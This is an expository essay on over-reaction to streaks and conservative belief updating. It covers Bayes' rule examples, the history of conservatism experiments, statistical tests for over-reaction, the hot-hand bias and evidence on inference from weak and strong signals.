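# Conservative belief updating as a remedy for over-reaction to streaks

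## What it means to over-react to a streak, and what conservatism would change

Conservative belief updating means giving new evidence less weight than one otherwise would. Psychologists began using the word "conservatism" in the 1960s for a mistake they saw in laboratory subjects, who changed their minds too little. The same habit might also remedy the opposite mistake of changing one's mind too much on little evidence. People often make this opposite mistake after a streak, which is a short run of similar outcomes. For example, a buyer drops an old supplier with years of decent service after a new one delivers on time three times in a row. Whether the buyer over-reacted depends on how much three deliveries should have changed the buyer's opinion, and the usual standard for judging that is Bayes' rule.

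### Bayes' rule in one example

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability for revising beliefs in light of data. It combines a prior, which is how plausible each hypothesis was before the data came in, with a likelihood, which is how probable the data are if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, which is the revised belief. Equivalently, for two hypotheses, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

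Suppose a learner (a person, a firm or a statistical procedure) has a known option that succeeds with probability 0.65. There are also new options, whose success rates follow a Beta(5,5) distribution, with its peak and average at 0.5. About one new option in six is better than the known one. The learner watches a few trials of one new option, then makes a single final choice between it and the known option.

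The new option succeeds three times out of three. A rate of 0.8 produces that streak with probability 0.512 and a rate of 0.5 with probability 0.125, so the streak is about four times as likely under 0.8. But rates near 0.5 were already about six times as common as rates near 0.8, so 0.5 is still more plausible. To compare all rates at once, the learner multiplies p⁴(1−p)⁴ by p³, which gives a Beta(8,5) distribution with an average of 8/13, or 0.615. In general, the estimate after s successes in n trials is (5+s)/(10+n), as if the learner had already seen ten trials of the new option and five had succeeded.

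That average is also the probability that the next trial succeeds, so it should be compared with 0.65. The known option is still better after three successes in three trials and slightly better after four in four, but five in five justifies a switch.

A learner with a uniform prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s successes in n trials, it estimates the rate as (1+s)/(2+n), as if it had seen only two earlier trials, one a success and one a failure.

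| Successes in a row | Estimate from the Beta(5,5) prior | Estimate from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.643 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.857 |

This learner switches after one success. Half of the options succeed on their first trial, and those options succeed 54.5% of the time afterward. So a learner that watches one trial and then acts on the uniform prior succeeds about 60% of the time overall. If it had watched no trials, it would have stayed with the known option and succeeded 65% of the time. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) uses a different choice between two actions to make the same point, that information can leave an over-reacting decision maker worse off than no information.

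### Over-reaction, under-reaction and conservatism

The Bayesian benchmark is the belief that Bayes' rule gives from the stated prior, here Beta(5,5), and the data. A learner over-reacts by moving further from the prior than the benchmark, and under-reacts by moving in the right direction but not as far. After three successes in three trials, the benchmark estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.615. Any estimate between those values is an under-reaction, while the estimate of 0.8 is an over-reaction because the learner moved by 0.3 instead of 0.115. An estimate below 0.5, such as that of a gambler who thinks a failure is due, is a different kind of mistake. Conservatism means giving new data less weight, either to bring an over-reacting learner back to the benchmark or to stop short of it on purpose.

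Calling the second learner an over-reactor is slightly unfair, because it applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to the wrong prior. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) counts a misspecified prior among the sources of bad posteriors, but specifies that the prior is bad from the point of view of someone else who knows better. "Over-reaction" has a definite meaning only if such a person exists, or at least if there is a track record of comparable options.

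The same behaviour can also come from over-counting the evidence. Benjamin's (2018) review of the experiments, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, describes departures from Bayes' rule with two exponents, one on the likelihood ratio and one on the prior odds. Under Bayes' rule, both equal one. An exponent below one on the prior odds is called base-rate neglect, and the learner with the uniform prior is its extreme case, because raising the Beta(5,5) density to the power zero makes it flat. A learner with the right prior that counted every trial five times would estimate (5+5s)/(10+5n), which simplifies to (1+s)/(2+n) and gives the same numbers as the right-hand column. The two learners would differ in how certain they were about the new option's rate, but their estimates, and so their choices here, would always agree.

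### Risk aversion and refusal to update

It is easy to mistake conservatism for caution about outcomes. Risk aversion concerns how much a person minds a bad result, and conservatism concerns how probable the person thinks the result is. If the final choice in the example pays off once, as a success or a failure, then risk aversion cannot affect it at all: anyone who prefers success to failure, however timid, does best to take the option with the higher probability of success. Damping the belief can change the choice. (Risk aversion would matter if the choice committed the learner to hundreds of uses, because an option with an uncertain rate might then bring a long run of failures.)

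Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, models this separation formally. The agent's utilities stay fixed, and the new belief is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. The agent follows Bayes' rule if the weight on the prior is zero and doesn't update at all if it is one. Ward Edwards, the psychologist behind the early experiments, made a similar separation on practical grounds in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966). He divided a decision into thirteen steps, and kept the revision of probabilities separate from the choice of an act and ahead of it.

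Refusal to update is thus the extreme case of conservatism. With enough data, a less conservative learner will still cross any threshold that Bayes' rule would eventually cross by a wide enough margin. Kovach illustrates the direction of conservative updating with someone who favours coal power but concedes that alternative energy would be better if the climate is changing. On learning of the scientific consensus, a conservative person may go on preferring coal. But no degree of conservatism can make a person who already favoured alternative energy switch to coal on that news. Kovach proves that for agents who maximise expected utility, this restriction on preferences is equivalent to the weighted average.

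The weight on the prior may depend on the news, which matters if conservatism is to be used as a cure. Kovach points out that an agent shows confirmation bias if it puts more weight on the prior when the evidence contradicts its existing opinion than when the evidence supports it. Uneven weights can also produce a separate bias, in which the agent responds more strongly to good news than to bad. A learner that discounted a new option's failures but took its successes at full value would satisfy the definition of conservatism, yet a mixed record would raise its opinion of the option.

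Philosophers use a similar term, "doxastic conservatism", for something else: theses that people should not revise their beliefs without good reason (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doxastic Conservatism*). A streak is a reason to revise a belief, and the dispute here is about how strong that reason is.

### Edwards's bookbags

When Edwards began his work at the University of Michigan, little was known about how well people process uncertain information, and he used Bayes' rule as the standard for judging their performance. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, a report to the US Air Force, describes a first experiment with a mock radar display that involved four hypotheses, twelve possible observations and 48 displayed conditional probabilities. The subjects overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones, an error in the direction that he and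 his colleagues "have come to call conservative".

The radar task may have been too hard, so Edwards and his student Lawrence Phillips analysed the simplest task they could find. A bookbag held 100 poker chips, mostly red or mostly blue, in proportions the subject knew. The experimenter drew twenty chips, putting each one back, and after every draw the subject said how probable it was that the bag was mostly red. Five undergraduates did this for 24 sequences, with no feedback. Their answers were also conservative, though less so than with the radar display. Where Bayes' rule gave a probability above 0.999, they tended to answer between 0.80 and 0.90.

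The best-known version is a hypothetical problem from 1968, which Benjamin works through. One container has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other has the reverse. Someone picks a container at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Most people's intuitive estimate of the probability that the chips came from the mostly red container is roughly 0.7 or 0.8. The correct answer is 0.97, because the prior odds are even and the likelihoods are 0.231 for the mostly red container and 0.008 for the other. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so only the surplus of four red chips counts, and the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about thirty to one.

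Another experiment in the 1965 report, with fifteen students, suggests how people arrive at such answers. Students who stated probabilities behaved as if the 70–30 bags were 55–45 bags. With 55–45 bags, the right answer to the problem with eight red and four blue would be 0.69.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments and gave what became the standard definition: people are conservative when their estimates change less from prior to posterior than Bayes' theorem prescribes. Subjects came closest to Bayes' rule when they stated odds on a logarithmic scale. They were also less conservative when each chip was less informative, and the 1965 report had already found that with nearly worthless data, estimates usually overshot Bayes' rule. Later work supports that exception. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, in *Overinference from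 Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, find the pattern their title describes in experiments, betting markets and financial markets.

Edwards's *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) estimates, as a rule of thumb, that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. The over-reacting learner in the running example errs in the opposite direction, treating one observation as if it were five.

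Edwards wanted to cure conservatism, so his 1966 report proposed that people judge only how strongly each item of evidence bears on the hypotheses, and that a computer multiply those judgments together. In a large simulation, this arrangement was at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor, with efficiency measured by how much certainty each drew from the same evidence. But the simulation had no independent standard of truth, so the extra certainty may not have meant extra accuracy.

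Not everyone accepted the diagnosis. Benjamin relates that when Daniel Kahneman first heard of this research in 1968, it seemed to him at odds with how often people jump to conclusions, and much of his later work with Amos Tversky was on people who update too much. Another objection is that the subjects may have been right to hold back. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, note that experimenters in these studies frequently did not draw at random but picked out the colour they wanted by touch. A participant who suspects this should give the chips less weight. If participants thought that the chip they were shown matched a truly random draw four times in five, the correct answer to Edwards's problem would drop from 0.97 to 0.88. For it to drop to 0.7, they would have to think the chip matched only about 63% of the time, and at 50%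 the chips would carry no information. Distrust that strong seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though distrust may well be part of it.

Distrust also leads to behaviour that Bayes' rule with full trust cannot explain. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites an experiment in which subjects updated less when the signal was improbable under both hypotheses, even though the likelihood ratio was the same. The paper also calls conservatism a notably robust experimental finding.

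### Two things the remedy can mean

For a learner that over-reacts to streaks, conservatism can mean correcting the estimate to what Bayes' rule would have given. It can also mean deliberately updating less than Bayes' rule prescribes. People who recommend "more conservative" updating do not always say which they mean, and the same adjustment can do either, depending on the learner.

A crude conservative rule halves every move away from 0.5. The learner with the uniform prior then estimates 0.65 after three successes in three trials, level with the known option, and switches after four successes instead of one. Four is still one too few, but much closer to the benchmark of five. The learner with the right prior correctly switched after five successes in a row, but with the same halving it needs sixteen.

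The case for repair is straightforward, provided that somebody knows the right prior. A learner can expect to gain by stopping short of the benchmark only if its model is wrong, because with a correct prior and likelihood the benchmark already makes the best use of the data. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that when the model is wrong, a conservative rule can outperform Bayes' rule in some classical learning problems, and that when the model is right, both rules still converge to the truth. Statisticians have proposed a similar rule, which raises the likelihood to a power below one. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) observes that a behavioural economist would class this as an error, while a statistician may find it an appealing guard against a wrong model.

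The new supplier could be such a case. The calculation of 8/13 treats the three deliveries as independent trials at a fixed rate. If the supplier took special care over the first few orders, or all three went out in the same quiet week, the three successes are weaker evidence than three independent trials would be, and no choice of Beta prior over a fixed rate allows for that.

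## How to test whether a learner over-reacts

An experimenter who sets the prior and the likelihoods can calculate the Bayesian benchmark and compare a learner's beliefs with it. Outside the laboratory, testers usually don't know the benchmark, so they have to look for patterns that a Bayesian would not produce, either in a record of forecasts and outcomes or in the learner's changing probabilities alone.

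### When the tester knows the prior and the likelihoods

The economist David Grether introduced the standard test in 1980. It estimates the two exponents described earlier, which become the coefficients of a straight-line equation after taking logarithms:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

The experimenter poses many problems with different priors and evidence, converts each stated probability into log odds, and uses regression to estimate the equation's two weights, c on the evidence and d on the prior. Under Bayes' rule, both equal one. A learner treats the evidence as stronger than it is if c is above one, and as weaker if c is below one. If d is below one, the learner gives the prior too little weight, which is known as base-rate neglect.

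Suppose one new supplier in six is good and delivers on time 80% of the time, and the rest do so 50% of the time. Three punctual deliveries have the same likelihood ratio as in the earlier example, about 4.1. The prior odds are 1 to 5, so the posterior odds are 0.82 to 1, which is a probability of 0.45. A buyer who answers 0.8 has over-reacted, but this answer fits many pairs of the exponents c and d. If d is one, c must be about 2.1, so the buyer is counting the evidence roughly twice. If c is one, d must be about 0.015, so the buyer is almost ignoring how rare good suppliers are.

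A second question with even prior odds can separate these explanations, because the last term of the equation is then zero and only c matters. The buyer who double-counts would answer 0.95, and the buyer who neglects the base rate would correctly answer 0.80. Similarly, evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses isolates d. Psychologists in the 1960s mostly reported a single "accuracy ratio" instead, the stated log posterior odds divided by the correct ones. Benjamin points out that this ratio mixes c and d whenever the priors are unequal. For the buyer who answered 0.8, it is about −7, which is not useful for estimating either c or d.

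Grether's own participants saw six draws and guessed which of two containers they came from, rather than stating probabilities. He therefore had to infer the coefficients from their choices, and the absolute size of such coefficients is hard to interpret. Stated probabilities avoid that problem but have a smaller one, since an answer of 0 or 1 has infinite log odds.

The regression also assumes that the learner believes what the experimenter says. The participant from the previous section, who suspects that a chip matches a truly random draw only four times in five, would reason correctly and still show a c of 0.58.

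Both c and d change with the problem, for instance with the size of the sample, so Benjamin uses them only to describe behaviour. A learner's c could be below one on average but above one after three observations. A test for over-reaction to streaks should therefore use samples as short as those streaks.

### When the tester has only forecasts and outcomes

Economic forecasters rarely reveal their priors, and nobody knows everything they have read. But many of them forecast the same outcome more than once. Suppose an analyst predicts that a firm's sales will grow by 4%, raises the forecast to 10% after a good quarter, and then sees growth of 7%. The revision was +6 points and the error, the outcome minus the latest forecast, was −3. With many such cases, a tester can fit this equation:

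outcome − latest forecast = a + b × (latest forecast − earlier forecast)

For a Bayesian with a correct model, b is zero, because such a forecaster knows the revision when making the latest forecast and would already have corrected for any error it predicted. A negative b indicates over-reaction, since outcomes then tend to fall short of the forecast after upward revisions and exceed it after downward ones, while a positive b indicates under-reaction. The coefficient also suggests how large the correction should be. If b is −0.5, multiplying each past revision by 1 + b, or one half, would have produced smaller squared errors than any other fixed multiplier.

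Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, give several reasons to be careful with this regression. It works badly when the series has little persistence, meaning that deviations from the average mostly disappear by the next period. With no persistence, a rational forecaster always predicts the average, so there are no forecast revisions to use in the regression. In their simulations of one kind of over-reacting forecaster, the confidence intervals became very wide once persistence fell below 0.5. This is a problem for studying streaks, because a recent run should change a forecast least when persistence is low.

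Noise alone can also make b negative. Suppose a rational forecaster's recorded forecasts contain small independent slips with variance s². If a slip makes the latest forecast too high, the revision is too high and the error too low by the same amount. Then b = −s²/(V + 2s²), where V is the variance of the genuine revisions. When the series has no persistence, V is zero and b is −0.5, however small the slips are. This forecaster could therefore get the same coefficient as an analyst who revises twice as much as the news warrants.

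Even without noise, the size of b depends on the forecaster's earlier forecasts as well as on their response to news, so working out from b how much they over-react requires a model of how they forecast.

Afrouzi and colleagues prefer to measure the persistence that a forecaster's predictions imply. They regress the forecast on the latest value of the series and compare the slope with the series' true persistence. If true persistence is 0.5 and the forecast rises by 0.8 for every one-point rise in the latest value, the forecaster reacts 1.6 times as strongly as a rational one would. The measure also works at low persistence, because the latest value still varies even when rational forecasts do not. But it requires that forecasters see only past values and that each value depend only on the one before it plus a random shock, conditions that are easy to arrange in an experiment but hard to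 guarantee elsewhere.

### When the tester has only a stream of probabilities

Suppose a voter thinks a party has a 35% chance of winning an election, then 54%, then 78%, then 44%. The tester doesn't know what news the voter heard or how informative it was. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that the tester can still learn something from these changes, because a Bayesian who changes her mind a lot should, on average, also become more certain.

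Let p be the current belief and q the next one. Movement is the squared change, (q − p)². Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the belief is 0 or 1. The fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting that fall from the movement and cancelling terms leaves

(2p − 1)(p − q)

The first factor is already known when the news arrives. For a Bayesian, the second averages zero, because today's belief must equal the expected value of tomorrow's (the martingale property). A learner that expected to be more confident tomorrow would already have reason to be more confident today. The product therefore averages zero, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, both at each step and summed over any number of steps. If the learner eventually finds out the answer, total expected movement must equal the initial uncertainty.

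Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the event that both land heads. The belief starts at 0.25, so the initial uncertainty is 0.1875. The table also includes a learner that over-reacts to a first head by raising its belief to 0.8 instead of 0.5.

| Tosses | Bayesian's beliefs | Movement | Over-reacting learner's beliefs | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.3125 | 0.25, 0.8, 1 | 0.3425 |
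| HT | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.3125 | 0.25, 0.8, 0 | 0.9425 |
| TH | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| TT | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | | 0.3525 |

The over-reacting learner's beliefs move nearly twice as much as its initial uncertainty allows. Most of the excess comes from the second row, where the learner has to abandon a belief it held too strongly. A tester could detect the excess from many such records without knowing that they involved coins.

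A single record of a learner's beliefs is occasionally enough to detect over-reaction. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has an expected movement of 0.25, so their movement exceeds 5 in at most one record in twenty. Augenblick and Rabin lower that cut-off to 2.69. A learner whose belief kept swinging between 0.2 and 0.8 would exceed 2.69 on the eighth swing. There is no equivalent test for too little movement, because a Bayesian who received little news would also move little.

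Excess movement alone doesn't show what caused it, because in simple settings both base-rate neglect and over-weighting of the evidence produce it. Someone who neglects base rates ends up less certain than a Bayesian who saw the same evidence, while someone who over-weights the evidence ends up more certain. But to make that comparison the tester has to know the Bayesian's beliefs, and the test was meant to work without them.

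Noise is a problem here as well. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to language models and notes that random slips with variance σ² add 2σ² to the movement at every step, while their effect on uncertainty largely cancels between the first and last beliefs. If the slips are typically 0.05, forty reports of a change add 0.2 to the movement, which is almost the whole allowance of a learner that starts at 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin think that modest noise does little harm, and that noise large enough to matter might count as a fault in the learner. They also advise against using the test on data with a total movement below 3, because the usual statistical approximations can then wrongly reject Bayesian learners.

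The test cannot detect errors in a step that starts at 0.5, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero there. A learner that always moved from 0.5 to 0.75, whatever the news, would clearly violate Bayes' rule but show no excess movement on that step. In effect, the test measures how far beliefs tend to fall back towards 0.5, so it detects a learner that starts undecided and jumps too far only when the learner's belief moves back.

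The probabilities must also all concern the same event. Estimates of an option's success rate are forecasts of a quantity, and their expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, so the tester must know that fall from another source. In the earlier example with the Beta(5,5) prior, the success rates of new options have a variance of 1/44, or 0.023, so a Bayesian can expect no more movement than that over any number of trials. The learner with the uniform prior exceeds this limit on the first trial, when its estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.667 or 0.333, a movement of 0.028.

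### Forecasts that drift in one direction

A forecast can creep in the same direction week after week even if the forecaster updates correctly, so this pattern is not a reliable sign of bad updating. Bayes' rule requires only that the average of the possible next beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equal the current belief. A small change that is easy to guess can therefore be balanced by a rare, large change in the other direction.

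Suppose a supplier has a 5% chance each week of missing a delivery, and a buyer forecasts the probability of at least one miss in the next ten weeks. The correct forecast starts at 0.40. If nothing goes wrong, it falls to 0.37, then 0.34, then 0.30, because fewer weeks remain. In about six cases out of ten there is no miss, and the forecast falls every week until it reaches zero. The buyer has made no mistake, because in the other cases the forecast jumps to one.

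Sluggish updating can produce a similar record, so a single record is weak evidence either way. A tester needs many questions, including those on which the rare jump happened, to see whether the changes in belief average zero. The tester can also use these data to check whether each change predicts the next. Augenblick and Rabin expect that check to work better than their own test on a learner that over-reacts and then corrects itself in the next period.

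### How a tester can misjudge a streak

Sometimes the tester must first estimate from data how much a streak predicts. The obvious estimate, the share of successes among all outcomes that followed a streak of successes, is biased. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) prove in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that in a finite sequence of independent trials, this share is on average lower than the true probability of success.

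Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show it. The table lists the eight equally likely sequences and, for each one, the share of heads among the tosses that come right after a head.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
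| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average over the six sequences with a defined share is 5/12, not 1/2, even though the tosses are independent and four of the eight tosses in the middle column are heads. The average falls below 1/2 because it gives every sequence equal weight. HHH contributes two heads and HTT only one tail, so each head in HHH gets half the weight of the tail in HTT.

The bias shrinks as the sequence gets longer but grows with the length of the streak. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only about 0.35. A tester who took 0.35 as the true probability would wrongly conclude that a learner that correctly predicted 0.5 expects streaks to continue. For streaks of one, the bias is closely related to a known error in estimating persistence from short series, so a tester who has to estimate the true persistence needs to take the same care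 when comparing it with the implied persistence.

The "hot hand" is the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had 26 players from Cornell University take about 100 shots each, from distances at which they scored roughly half the time. The players scored on 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and on 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. For three decades this was a standard example of people over-reacting to streaks.

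Miller and Sanjurjo point out that a player with a constant 50% chance of making each of 100 shots would be expected to show a difference of −8 points rather than zero. When they corrected for this using each player's own scoring rate, the average difference rose from +3 points to +13, which is about the gap between a median and a top three-point shooter in the NBA. The correction was larger in a later replication with only 40 shots per player, where the difference rose from −2 points to +18.

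A permutation test confirmed the result. The test shuffles the order of a player's hits and misses many times and calculates the same difference for each shuffle. The shuffled sequences contain the bias too, so comparing the real sequence with them needs no correction. Another remedy for the bias is to keep collecting data until a fixed number of outcomes have followed a streak.

The bias could mislead learners as well as researchers. Miller and Sanjurjo (2016), in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?*, describe a learner that watches many short sequences and gives each the same weight, however few relevant outcomes it contains. Such a learner may believe forever that streaks tend to end, because its experience seems to confirm it.

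### What remains disputed about the hot hand

Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept that the original method was biased, but they separate three questions that people often conflate: whether shooting is streaky, how streaky it is, and whether people overestimate its streakiness. They find good evidence that shooting is streaky, though in the Cornell data that evidence comes mostly from one man, "Shooter 109", who at one stage missed 15 shots out of 18 and then made 16 in a row. Without him, only one of their eight main tests on the whole group remains significant at the 5% level.

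The experiment was too small to reveal a moderate hot hand, so the other players may have had one too. Suppose half of all players became 3.8 percentage points more accurate after three hits and 3.8 points less accurate after three misses, which Ritzwoller and Romano consider a generous assumption given how much NBA players differ. By their approximation, detecting this four times in five would take about 17,000 shots. The Cornell experiment had about 2,500, and none of the four shooting experiments they examine was large enough. The +13-point figure is therefore an unreliable guide to the typical player.

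Only the last of the three questions bears on over-reaction, and it is still open. In the 1985 survey, fans expected a hypothetical 50% shooter to make 61% of shots after a hit and 42% after a miss. That 19-point gap seems far too large, but the survey item concerned one previous shot, not three, and its wording may have suggested that streaks exist. In the believers' favour, Miller and Sanjurjo report that semi-professional players who had not watched the experiment could rank their teammates by how much each improved after three hits. But players could rank their teammates correctly and still greatly exaggerate every improvement.

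Ritzwoller and Romano propose asking an observer, before each shot, for the probability that it will go in, and paying the observer for accurate forecasts. The tester could then compare how much the observer's probability rises after a streak with how much the player's hit rate rises, if the player takes enough shots to measure the change in hit rate.

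## Evidence on inference from a few observations

When experimenters ask people to infer something fixed from a few observations, such as which of two bags a chip came from, most people change their minds too little. Benjamin found this even in small samples, one of several results that surprised him. His review covers about 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers in which people judged between two hypotheses using a signal with two possible values, both equally informative.

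He also found base-rate neglect, which can make people over-react even when they under-use the evidence. In the earlier example of three punctual deliveries, the correct probability of a good supplier was 0.45. A buyer who gives the deliveries 80% of their proper weight, but the prior only 50%, arrives at 0.58.

The experiments that showed people a single chip or ball also never used a mixture closer to even than 60–40, so they did not test how people respond to the weakest evidence.

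### From weak signals to strong ones

Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people one card from one of two decks. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse proportions. Each person then stated the probability that the card came from each deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the fractions hard to work out. Signal strength, meaning how much the card should change a Bayesian's beliefs, ranged from a likelihood ratio of 1.02 to about 20.

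On a logarithmic scale, where the strengths of independent signals add up, participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from over-inference (treating a signal as stronger than it is) to under-inference at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which is the strength of a card when 64% of one deck is of its suit. In a follow-up with another 500 people, where the prior probability of one deck was a half, a third or a quarter, the switch came at a ratio of about 2.1.

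The over-inference was small in percentage points. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the first experiment, people overshot by at most about 1.5 points after a weak card, but fell about seven points short after the strongest ones. Treating the weakest signal as twice as strong as it is only means answering 51% instead of 50.5%. The results were similar with a prior of one third, where the nearest round numbers are different, so rounding to the next whole number probably doesn't explain the overshoot. An error of one point matters mainly because weak signals are common and the errors can add up.

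Card decks resemble a mathematics test, so the next experiment used basketball. Its 500 participants, all NBA fans, read scenarios from an imaginary game. They learned a team's probability of winning, calculated from past games, and then revised it after each of four possessions. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence about who will win, but one near the end is strong evidence. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times their proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of theirs.

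Nobody knows the correct probabilities in real markets, so Augenblick and colleagues compared the movement of beliefs with the fall in uncertainty. They did this for more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and for options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018, whose prices imply probabilities for the index's future level. In both cases, news becomes more informative as the outcome approaches.

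| Setting | Weak signals | Strong signals | Where the error changes direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card decks, even prior | More than 2 times the proper weight | About two-thirds of the proper weight | Likelihood ratio of about 1.8 |
| Card decks, various priors | Over-inference | Under-inference | Likelihood ratio of about 2.1 |
| Basketball scenarios | 1.6 times the proper weight | Less than two-thirds of the proper weight | Third quarter |
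| Sports betting | Too much movement early in the game | Too little movement late in the game | Before the end; in basketball, around the end of the third quarter |
| S&P 500 options | Too much movement months ahead | Movement level with or below the fall in uncertainty | About ten trading days before expiry |

The excess in the betting markets was again modest, equivalent on average to the implied probability rising three percentage points and falling back for no reason in each twenty-fourth of a game. The excess in the options was larger, equivalent to a rise and fall of nearly six points every four trading days.

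Market prices are weaker evidence of over-inference than the experiments, because they also reflect base-rate neglect, attitudes to risk and random noise. Noise could explain some of the excess price movement early on, but not why prices move too little near the end.

### A default strength

Augenblick and colleagues explain these results by supposing that people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Knowing that their idea is rough, they pull it towards a strength that seems typical. This raises their estimates of weak signals and lowers their estimates of strong ones. In the version they fitted to the data,

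perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

where strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, k and β both equal one. If β were zero, every signal would seem equally strong. In the model, β is the share of the variation in people's rough estimates that reflects real differences in strength, with the rest being error. The estimates were 0.76 for the first card experiment, 0.61 for the follow-up and 0.41 for basketball.

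So over-inference from weak signals can come from a kind of caution. Shrinking an unreliable estimate towards the average is usually good practice, but here the learner shrinks their estimate of how informative the evidence is, which makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is.

Some details support this explanation. The pattern was stronger in the early rounds, before participants had much practice, and among people whose answers were more erratic or who did worse on a short test of reflective thinking. When both decks had the same composition, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so people generally did not react to cards that carried no information. The explanation fails if people overlook weak news. It also fails if they are unsure which way the news points, because they should then shade their answers towards no reaction.

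The turning point between over-inference and under-inference varies with the setting. For basketball, the fitted values imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so people would over-infer from a signal with a ratio of 1.5 if it came from cards but under-infer if it came from basketball.

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a related theory in 1992 that uses similar terms differently. Their "strength" is how extreme the evidence looks, such as the proportion of heads, and their "weight" is how much the evidence should count, which depends on factors such as sample size. Signal strength, as measured by the likelihood ratio, combines the two. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in seventeen both give three more heads than tails, and both make the 60% rate 3.4 times as likely as the 40% rate. Griffin and Tversky's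 theory predicts more confidence after three out of three, because people look at the proportion and neglect the number of tosses.

Their theory therefore applies directly to short streaks, while the curve above describes reactions to one signal at a time. Augenblick and colleagues also confirmed that people react less to several cards than to a single card with the same total strength. The reduction was about the same at every strength, which suggests that it is separate from the effect of strength.

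How a learner groups the results may then determine whether a streak counts as weak or strong evidence. In the supplier example, one punctual delivery has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 (80% against 50%). Augenblick and colleagues ran a matching version of the card experiment, with one evenly mixed deck and one lopsided deck, and estimated k at 0.84 and β at 0.56. If those values carried over, a buyer who started from an even prior and updated after every delivery would reach odds of 5.2 to 1, while one who judged all three deliveries at once would reach 2.8 to 1. The correct odds are 4.1 to 1. Both errors are much smaller than that of the learner who counts every trial five times, so misjudged strength alone is unlikely to explain such extreme over-reaction.

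### More hypotheses and more features

Most of these experiments offer two hypotheses, but a new supplier's success rate could be almost anything. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, show that the number of possible rates matters a great deal. They describe an asset whose price rises with a probability of either 70% or 30%, each equally likely beforehand. After one rise, the estimated chance of another should go from 0.50 to 0.58. If the probability could also be 40%, 50% or 60%, the estimate should reach only 0.54. They argue that people focus on the 70% type in both cases, because it is the most typical of a price rise. This leads to a larger error with five types than with two.

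Ba and colleagues tested 3,856 people with bags of red and blue balls. Participants saw one ball and stated the probability that it came from each bag. With two equally likely bags, people generally under-reacted. With three, a majority over-reacted, whatever the mixtures of colours. As the number of bags increased to eleven, a larger share of people over-reacted and the size of the error grew. In an older experiment by Phillips and Edwards, people under-reacted with ten bags, but those bags were of only two kinds. Ba and colleagues suspect that people group identical bags together.

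In their model, people first give too much weight to the hypothesis that best fits the signal, then process the result imprecisely, which pulls their answers back towards treating all hypotheses as equally likely. Imprecision alone accounted for all the predictable variation with two bags but only 36% of it in complex problems, where the full model captured 92%. Complexity alone is not enough to cause over-reaction, since people under-reacted on average in a variant of the five-bag task that removed the cue that made one bag stand out as typical.

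When one of two bags was more likely beforehand, people also over-reacted to a ball that pointed to the other bag and under-reacted to a ball that confirmed what they expected. Both results make over-reaction by the buyer more plausible than the older literature suggests. The supplier's rate could take many values, and a streak from an untried supplier is surprising if most suppliers are mediocre.

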